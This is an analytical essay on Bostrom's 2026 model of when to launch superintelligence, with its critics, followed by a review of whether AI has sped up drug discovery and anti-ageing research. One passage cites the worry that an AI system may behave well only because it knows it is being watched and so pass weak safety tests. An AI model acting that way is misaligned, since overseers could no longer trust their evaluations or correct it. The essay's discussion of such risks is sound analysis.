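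Hughes's solution is public money. *Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014), which he drafted in Paris with David Wood and others, begins by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous". In 2002 he had proposed that a national health insurance programme cover genetic choice and enhancement after tests for safety. This would do more for poor families than waiting for the price to fall, but a public insurer cannot pay for everything. It would have to decide which traits were worth improving, and perhaps whether to keep paying for the care of children whose parents had turned down a free test. Eugenicists also let the state decide which traits were worth improving, so Hughes's plan would need strong legal protection for parents who refuse.

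## Does delaying AI cost more lives than it saves?

Andreessen calls slowing down AI that could have saved lives a form of murder, and More reminded Yudkowsky in January 2026 that everyone alive is already dying of old age. Both men were describing a real harm from delay, but neither calculated how much risk would be worth taking to avoid it. Nick Bostrom did so a month later in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She may die during surgery, but she will die without it, and she also has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

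Bostrom wrote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* from a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by what it does to people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. In the discussion under the paper's LessWrong copy, he said he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and its implications are worth working out.

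### The break-even risk

About 170,000 people die every day. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would stop ageing and so lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, though accidents and violence would still kill some of them each year. Bostrom considers the figure conservative.

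Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone at once with probability x. The average person could then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, against 40 if nobody ever launched it. The two are equal when

x = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

So launching now raises life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above 97%. But this average can make the gamble look better than it is. At a risk of 95%, expected lifespan rises from 40 to 70 years, even though everyone would die today in 19 cases out of 20.

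If superintelligence left ageing alone and added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom's general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33.3% to 66.7% in the second.

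### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Researchers can use a delay to make AI safer, while other people go on dying. Bostrom's timing model compares these two effects. If people launch superintelligence after t years, when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to p, the average person can expect

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p) × 1,400 years.

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400.

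Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains each year.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |

Waiting is worthwhile at first, because another year removes about five percentage points of risk and only 2.5% of people die in it. By the time the risk is 19%, another year removes about two points. It also costs 2.5% of people an 81% chance of a very long life, which is again about two points, so further waiting gains nothing. Bostrom's formula puts the best level of risk at

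(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r measures how fast the risk shrinks and equals 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the answer is 18.6%. A 50% risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and the table of waiting times in the paper has the same figure.

The printed table has one mistake, which a LessWrong reader found by rebuilding the model. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The mistake does not affect the argument.

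If the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, and if it starts at 5%, people should launch at once. Long waits make sense only when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, or when the starting risk is very high. If a 50% risk halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by 1% a year, there is no reason to wait, since a year's delay would remove half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people died.

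### The death rate in the model

The whole cost of waiting in Bostrom's model depends on a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which is more than three times the actual rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of eight billion people. Bostrom got 2.5% by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, as though a ten-year-old were as likely to die this year as a ninety-year-old. Most people die late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

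The best launch date depends on the death rate around that date. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait in the example above would be nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, which shortens the best wait a little but leaves it far above nine years.

The same correction shows that the best date varies widely with age. With typical death rates in a rich country and the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, an 80-year-old who wanted only to live as long as possible would want superintelligence in two or three years. A 20-year-old with the same aim would want to wait nearly thirty years, until her late forties, when her own chance of dying had begun to matter. Bostrom accepts that the old and the young have conflicting interests. He also says that anyone who is sick, poor or miserable has less to lose and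 should prefer an earlier date.

### Discounting and the taste for risk

Most people would value a year of life in the 34th century less than next year, so Bostrom reruns the model with three cumulative changes. The table calculates the break-even risk from his formulas. The other columns assume, as before, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What people value | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
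|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Each later year 3% less | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, and extra years bring diminishing returns | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The first change lowers the famous 97% break-even risk the most. With a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years become equivalent to 33 and the 40 years to 18, so the break-even risk drops to 44%. The best length of delay hardly changes, because it depends on how fast safety improves compared with how fast people die.

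The last row covers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan or instant death. He uses a curve from health economics in which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. But a person with 40 years left whose preferences followed that curve, and who did not discount the future, would give up those years for an even chance of death or about 102 years. Many people would surely refuse. Economists fitted such curves to choices about lifetimes of ordinary length, and nobody has yet been able to choose between lifetimes of several centuries.

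### Priority for the worst off

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch of AI, because old and sick people are badly off and cannot wait for a safer one. He finds that poor countries are not an exception, because although their people are younger, they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

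An obvious reply is that old people have already had their share of life, so extra years past about seventy add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He accepts that, if it were right, it would be best to wait considerably longer, but he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a 1998 study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Since they wanted to go on living even in poor health, they would presumably want to in good health.

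The priority argument is weaker than the rest of the paper, because Bostrom decides who is worst off by looking at what happens without superintelligence. A six-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe ends up with less life than almost anyone who dies of old age. If we instead give priority to the people who would be worst off after a launch, a failed launch would add billions of people to that group.

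### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a more detailed model that separates the years before AGI exists from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later as the easy problems run out.

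In one of his scenarios, researchers reduce the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that and 2% from then on. If the risk is 50% when AGI arrives, it falls to 26% in the first 1.3 years. At 5% a year, the rate he often assumes for research before AGI, it would fall only to 47% in that time. So he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

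In some scenarios, Bostrom finds it best to speed up progress toward AGI. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. In this case, he finds it best to build AGI at once, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The answer is different if we count deaths. The table shows how many of every hundred people alive today would die before the launch or because of it.

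| | AGI now, then a pause of 1.3 years | AGI in ten years, then the same pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 26% | 16% |
| Deaths per hundred people, at the model's 2.5% a year | 29 | 36 |
| Deaths per hundred people, at the actual 0.8% a year | 27 | 23 |

Going faster saves lives in the model only because the model's death rate is three times today's actual rate. At the actual rate, going faster leads to more deaths, because the extra ten points of risk outweigh the deaths during the wait. Bostrom can still defend speed on the grounds that people would enjoy a better life sooner, which his full model includes.

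The late pause also depends on an assumed burst of safety progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that researchers can learn little from a system that behaves well only because it knows they are watching. Bostrom includes weak safety tests in another version of the model. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so a few passes do little to distinguish it from a much safer one.

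Somebody would also have to be able to stop. The simplest pause, in Bostrom's view, is for the leading company to use up its lead, since this needs no new agency and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the leaders' advantage at a small number of months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. A longer one would need a government or an international agreement. He lists what might then go wrong:

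- the pause comes too early, and people lose patience before the time when it would help most
- the work moves to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects
- chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends
- the apparatus that enforces the pause becomes oppressive
- a temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban.

A LessWrong reader objected that most of these are ways a pause could fail, not arguments against a pause that works. But a government can only choose to attempt a pause, so it has to consider how the attempt may go wrong. It also has to consider how an attempt to speed up AI may go wrong, and Bostrom gives no similar list for that. He does say that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

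### What people want besides a long life

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom reduces people to the length and quality of their own lives, when most people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that a grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandson's sake, while her grandson may want to hurry it for hers. Bostrom suspects that these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of love for particular people, but the wish for humanity to continue favors delay, and no comparable wish favors hurrying.

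Some people do not want a much longer life, as Pew found when it asked Americans about living to 120. Some of them might change their minds if the extra years were healthy. Until they do, an average that credits each of them with 1,400 years of life does not reflect what they have said they want.

The comparison with surgery has another weakness. A patient consents to her own operation, and if it fails, her family survives her. Launching the AI would risk everyone's life, including those of people who had refused and children too young to be asked. Bostrom answers that a doctor can explain the odds without deciding for the patient, and that his analysis does the same without settling who should choose. That defends his calculation but leaves open whether a company may take the gamble for the rest of us, even if the odds are good.

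### Reading 97% as permission

In a footnote, Bostrom says that we can treat the risk of doom as the share of humanity that superintelligence would kill. One reader turned this into a bargain in which somebody kills 97% of people today so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this bargain monstrous, but in the simple model it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors of the bargain can have children.

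Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He said the simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and that the later models add other considerations. He added that there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting a technology develop, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These are fair replies, but his own thresholds appear under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers who quote the number as permission have some basis for doing so.

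The 97% figure is also based on the assumptions that a catastrophe means a quick death and that success means a long life for everybody. Two changes, which readers also raised, lower it considerably. If only one person in ten got the treatment and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery under a machine or a tyrant, as bad as the 1,400 years after a success would be good, the break-even risk would be about 49%. Bostrom left such outcomes out, so the 97% is not useful to someone who considers them likely.

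### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies too. This holds only if nothing else can stop ageing. If other medicine cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, then under his simple formula the prospect of a longer life would never justify accepting a risk from AI. In his fuller model, with a 3% discount rate, the best pause in one scenario rises from 1.3 years to 6.3.

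Bostrom concedes that the prospect of slower aging would change the best date for AI, even before anyone had received a treatment. In his example, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. People might then wait fifty years for safer AI and face a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years.

His critics complain that he never estimates how likely this is, though he models the speed of safety research in great detail. The main tables therefore treat progress in ordinary medicine as zero. When a reader raised cryonics, Bostrom agreed that progress there, or better still in longevity medicine, would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay. He added that longevity progress had been slow so far and that weaker AI might speed it up. That possibility also helps the other side, because if AI short of superintelligence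 can slow ageing, there is less reason to build the dangerous kind quickly. David Wood's proposal to fund experiments on middle-aged mice relies on the same reasoning.

### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was struck by how uncharacteristic it is of Bostrom to consider only people alive today. Twenty-three years earlier, Bostrom had published "Astronomical Waste", one of the essays longtermists rely on. He estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support about 10^23 human lives. A delay in settling them would waste an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would waste far more. Because the stars will last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point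 would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The two papers are compatible because they start from different views about who counts. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have a reason to want speed as well as safety, since some of those people might live to benefit. He had planned to include the impersonal view in the 2026 paper, but left it for later work that he said "might never get done".

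Other writers had already studied timing from an impersonal perspective. Binder's 2021 paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity that advanced AI might remove. In the model, the best time to deploy AGI is when waiting another year would reduce the AI risk by no more than the risk that something else destroys humanity in that year. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept much more.

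Suppose the risk from AI starts at the same 50% and falls by 10% a year, and humanity has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in any year without AI. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years, until the AI risk was below 1%. Someone who cares only about the lifespans of living people would wait about nine years in Bostrom's model. The person-affecting view leads to an earlier date because a person is far more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct.

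A small concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader considered people who would give up 10% of their own expected lifespan for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months maximizes their own expected lifespan, at 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and moves the launch to 11 years from now, by which time the risk has fallen from 19% to 6%. The delay can be this long because expected lifespan changes little around the date that maximizes it. This is the most damaging result for the case for haste, because most people probably care about future generations at least that much.

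Another critic asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile and then lived happily until death. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing is wrong with this beyond any distress it caused the living, but almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live in distant centuries. That is true, but caring less about future people is different from not minding if there are none, and only the second attitude supports the paper's shorter waits.

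### Barnett's answer to "Astronomical Waste"

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate work, defends speeding up AI without relying on a strict person-affecting view. He argues that the reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might leave no intelligent life to settle the stars, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the stars themselves. On this view the loss would be the eight billion people now alive, which Barnett calls an absolute disaster, but not the 10^23 who might have followed. He then weighs that disaster against the lives AI could save.

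He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 620 million, but his conclusion still holds, since cutting the risk by one point would prevent only 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A year of ordinary deaths equals about 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk, so for someone who counts only people alive today, a delay is worthwhile if each year of it cuts the risk by more than that.

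Barnett's objection to "Astronomical Waste" works only if a civilisation of machines is a fair substitute for a human one. He says people who doubt that machines could be conscious give no good reason for thinking only biology can produce minds of value. But even conscious machines might want things we would find worthless or cruel, and someone who loves human music, jokes and families could reasonably consider their disappearance a far larger loss than eight billion deaths.

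His other argument is that very long-term effects are too uncertain to guide policy. Nobody would start a war because of its expected benefits over the next billion years, so he wants critics to show that a delay would permanently improve the future. That is a reasonable demand of most policies, but extinction is unusual because we can confidently predict that if nobody is alive in 2100, nobody will be alive in 2200.

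Barnett also thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, noticed the faults and fixed them, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. His argument is plausible only for faults that people survive, and engineers caught some faults in aeroplanes by delaying the planes for tests.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

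The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year. Except in the last row, the goal is to maximise the expected lifespan of people now alive.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple model | 9 years | 19% |
| Success brings a million years of life instead of 1,400 | 9 years | 19% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 19 years | 6% |
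| Other medicine halves the yearly death rate | 15 years | 10% |
| The yearly death rate is 0.8%, as it is now | Nearly 20 years | 6% |
| Safety research removes only 1% of the risk each year | None | 50% |
| Safety research halves the risk each year | 4 years | 3% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 38 years | Under 1% |

Several readers complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom admitted that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". The second row shows that the exact number hardly matters, as long as success means a very long life. Whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all matters much more, since the wait roughly doubles if people gain only 20 years of life.

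The most awkward assumption is the speed of safety research, because someone who expects slow progress can end up recommending haste. If research removes 1% of the risk each year, Bostrom's model tells someone who counts only the living to launch at once, at a risk of 50%, while someone who counts only humanity's survival should wait about 170 years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect slow progress, and on Bostrom's simple assumptions even a 95% risk that never fell would justify an immediate launch for the sake of the living. They can resist that conclusion by caring about future people, giving less weight to distant years, or relying on a generation of more intelligent researchers to speed up safety work.

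## Has AI sped up life extension and cognitive enhancement?

Operating early on Bostrom's heart patient helps her only if the surgeon can cure her. More, Andreessen and Barnett all assume that faster AI progress means faster improvement of human bodies or minds, and by late 2026 there are enough results to check this assumption.

Most of the results concern treating disease rather than enhancement. For cognitive enhancement, it also matters whether AI provides help or lasting change. A chatbot may help someone write better essays, but her own ability has improved only if she still writes better without it.

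### Amodei's prediction

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes this passage. Amodei expected the progress to include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

Amodei thinks a handful of discoveries, such as cheap gene sequencing and CRISPR gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and that a small number of researchers make them, often the same people several times. That suggests skill matters more than luck. "Powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run in millions of copies, would supply far more of that skill, so he expects such discoveries to come at least ten times as often. He doesn't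 expect a thousandfold increase because cells would still take time to grow and patients would still take time to get better. Shimabukuro (2026), looking back at the essay, stresses that Amodei allowed for slow experiments and trials from the start.

He also thought the human lifespan might double to 150. His reason, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, is that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". This is the weakest part of the forecast, because most of the earlier gain came from saving children and young adults from infections. An American who reached 65 in 1900 could expect about 12 more years, compared with about 18 in 2000. To get to 150, medicine would have to slow ageing itself, which it has never done in people, and Bostrom's 1,400 years would take much more.

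Amodei's forecast counts from the arrival of powerful AI. In a 2026 essay, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagined that happening around 2027. The forecast period would then end between 2032 and 2037, so no result from 2026 can refute the forecast. The results can test its assumption that better AI is already speeding up medical progress.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI will quickly speed up life extension and cognitive enhancement. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on changes in people and organisations. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Drug development involves both kinds of task.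 A computer can check whether a molecule should fit a protein, but finding out whether the drug helps requires testing it in patients.

Amodei and his critics agree that trials are slow. They disagree about how many trials a much cleverer researcher would need.

### Drugs that AI helped to find

The best test case so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to search biological data for a protein that drives the disease, and the system picked TNIK. A second system then generated molecules that might block TNIK. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's founder, compares this to "scanning a lock and generating a key that fits the lock", according to The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026).

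*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. The company's average across projects is now 13 months, compared with an industry norm of two and a half to four years, according to the developers' own account in Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI Meets IPF*.

The drug then had to go through the same trials as any other. After safety tests in healthy volunteers, 71 Chinese patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6). The smallest gain that matters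 to patients is about 80 millilitres, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review.

That is encouraging, because the approved drugs used in the trial only slow the loss of lung capacity. But the trial was small, and chance could still explain the result. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 millilitres, with a range from about −11 to 248. Patients on the other two doses did not improve meaningfully, according to GEN. AJMC reports that the researchers called the quality-of-life results ["largely inconclusive"]. Seven patients, four of whom were also taking an older IPF drug, dropped out because of liver damage. None of this is unusual for a small trial meant mainly to test safety.

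Other AI-assisted drugs have had mixed results. PharmaVoice reports that a drug tested by Recursion, another AI drug company, reduced polyps in patients with an inherited bowel disease by a median of 43% in three months. AI had suggested this use, but the drug came from the Japanese company Takeda. Recursion dropped other projects after disappointing trials. Verge Genomics used AI to find the target for a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug failed in its first trial.

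The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that beat an approved rival in a large trial in June. The FDA should decide on it early in 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its developers began around 2016 with physics simulations and a target that other scientists had already validated. Even if it does, the work will have taken about eleven years by the time of the decision.

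Success rates across many drugs are more informative than the results of any single drug. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, which mostly tests safety, well above the historical average. About 40% passed phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, a rate similar to that of other drugs. The sample was small, and phase II data remain limited. Of 117 AI-discovered drugs in an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026, only eight had completed phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

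How many more drugs AI could get through clinical trials depends on which phase it improves. The FDA roughly estimates that 70% of drugs get through phase I, 33% through phase II and 25 to 30% through phase III, which compares the drug with existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Out of 100 drugs, 70 would get through phase I, 23 through phase II and about six through phase III. If AI raised the phase I rate to 85%, about eight would get through all three. If it instead doubled the phase II rate, about 13 would.

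*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a September review by field insiders in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", as Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Writing in Timmerman Report, they explain that a molecule that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine. They note that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. AI can increase the first number without doing much to increase the second. Santoro (2026) similarly argues that the search for molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part.

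An accelerationist can reasonably reply to some of this that drugs now in late trials were developed with AI from five or more years ago, which was far weaker than the systems that proved famous theorems in 2026. If those newer systems are also better at biology, their drugs would hardly have had time to reach patients. bearablylight, in *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, adds that if AI works and only the pipeline is slow, approvals should eventually surge from their steady level of about fifty a year. That has not happened, and it is too early to expect it, so nobody can cite a surge as a reason to hurry now.

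### Drugs against ageing

Insilico chose TNIK partly because the protein seems to be involved in ageing as well as scarring. So the company later measured nearly 3,000 proteins in blood taken from 42 of the 71 patients at the start of the trial and after two, four and twelve weeks. It then applied six "ageing clocks", programs that use such proteins to estimate a person's age or risk of death. Insilico and outside colleagues published the result in September 2026.

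All six clocks shifted towards a younger age in patients on the drug and changed little in the placebo group. At week four, the clocks that estimate calendar age had fallen by 2.7 to 3.5 years. Six groups had built the clocks in different ways, so the agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of one program. Zhavoronkov spoke of adding three years to everyone's life.

The results don't support the claim that the drug slowed ageing. Over twelve weeks, even a drug that stopped ageing completely would leave a patient only about 0.2 years younger than she would otherwise have been. A drop of three years within a month must mean that the drug either reversed ageing or changed the blood in some other way. The shift also levelled off after week four, whereas if the drug slowed ageing, the gap between the groups would start small and keep growing.

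The simplest explanation is that the drug reduced inflammation in the lungs. IPF changes blood proteins in some of the same ways as old age, so treating it could make blood look younger without affecting the rest of the body. The researchers say they can't yet separate the two. Knowing which dose lowered biological age most might help, but press accounts disagree. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, reports the clearest drop in patients on 60 milligrams once a day, the only group whose lungs improved. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports the largest drop in those on 30 milligrams twice a day, whose lungs did not improve. If The Next Web is right, lung repair is a less convincing explanation.

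Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard biologist who helped build one of the clocks, told The New York Times that this was the first study to show clearly that predicted biological age can fall. He also said that the sample was small and that the clocks are not always reliable. The company has not taken the next step of looking for the same shift in healthy people.

In March 2026 Rubedo Life Sciences reported the first human data on a drug aimed at worn-out cells that build up with age. After a month, the thickened skin of psoriasis patients was 20% thinner, according to BriefGlance's *Rubedo's Anti-Aging Drug Shows Early Promise in Human Trials* (2026). The drug is a skin treatment, and it is unclear how much AI contributed to it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, the ageing company that Altman funds, said a specialised model had redesigned two of the proteins that turn adult cells back into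 stem cells. The new versions switched on some signs of that change more than fifty times as strongly as the natural ones. AI's role is clear here, but the work was done in laboratory dishes.

So far, then, AI has helped to produce one human trial with a measured outcome related to ageing, in people who were seriously ill.

### From thirteen years to nine

Suppose an ageing drug takes five years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI cuts discovery to one year and the trials stay the same, the total falls from thirteen years to nine. Many people would be alive because the drug arrived nearly a third sooner. But even if discovery took no time, testing and approval would still take eight years, so speeding up discovery alone could make the whole process at most about 1.6 times as fast, far short of tenfold.

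Zhavoronkov describes the same limit in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). He says his company's record for reaching a drug candidate is 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Most drugs fail, which changes the analysis. Suppose a field's first two drugs each fail after four years of trials, its third succeeds, and researchers start each one only after learning from the previous one.

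| | Two failures | The success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 × (5 + 4) | 5 + 8 | 31 years |
| AI cuts discovery to one year | 2 × (1 + 4) | 1 + 8 | 19 years |
| AI also avoids both failures | 0 | 1 + 8 | 9 years |

In this case, AI could make the field more than three times as fast. After quicker discovery, the largest part of the gain comes from not testing the wrong drugs. The best argument for Amodei's side is that a researcher who understood ageing well enough would need fewer rounds of trial and error. A higher success rate in phase II would be evidence for this, but AI-discovered drugs have so far looked ordinary there.

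### What could shorten the trials

Rentosertib's history suggests that much of the eight years goes to recruiting patients and moving between trials, rather than waiting for the drug to act. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial ran from June 2023 to August 2024 because recruiting 71 people took nine months. Another 25 months passed before the first patient in phase III took a dose. That trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. Recruiting them at the earlier pace of about eight a month would take more than three years, though adding hospitals could cut that to one.

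AI might help clinical trials find eligible patients and write the paperwork. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski consulted, fears it won't help with more than that. He says the large costs come from opening hundreds of trial sites, negotiating with them and monitoring the data. Robert Nelsen, another investor, wants regulatory reform as well as more biological data.

Institutions can move much faster in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech had a covid vaccine authorised in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments bought doses before anyone knew whether they worked. But covid was spreading so quickly that a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers produced a result in months. Trials of life-extension treatments would take longer because old age kills more slowly.

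How long a trial takes depends on how much the drug lowers the death rate. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 31/(ln h)² deaths for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where h is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial might enroll 3,000 people aged about seventy, of whom 2% would die each year without the drug.

- If the drug cuts deaths by a fifth, h is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. At 1.8% a year across both groups, that takes nearly twelve years.
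- If it cuts deaths by half, h is 0.5 and 65 deaths are enough. The trial could finish in about a year and a half.

Amodei made this argument in 2024, saying that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports him, provided the drug starts to work soon after people take it. A much stronger ageing drug would be much quicker to prove effective, and AI might find one. Until then, researchers could get an answer sooner by enrolling more people or by counting age-related diseases as well as deaths. With 12,000 volunteers, a trial would show the smaller effect in about three years. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79, would count both diseases and deaths, but its planners still expected it to take six years.

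Using an ageing clock instead of survival data in trials would replace years of waiting with four weeks of blood tests. No regulator accepts this at present, and there is good reason for caution. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs suppressed them, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo. A clock that predicts death in untreated people may likewise be misleading once a drug changes the proteins it measures.

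Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, favours the more modest idea of building ageing measures into ordinary disease trials. If dozens of companies stored blood samples and followed their patients for years, researchers could learn whether patients with younger readings really live longer. This would cost little, and AI would help with the analysis, but the follow-up would still take years.

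### Choosing embryos

Couples can already buy a form of cognitive enhancement for their children. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect, was offering to rank 100 embryos by predicted IQ for up to $50,000 and promising gains of more than six IQ points. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling a $5,999 analysis that compares up to 20 embryos on disease risks and traits including height and IQ.

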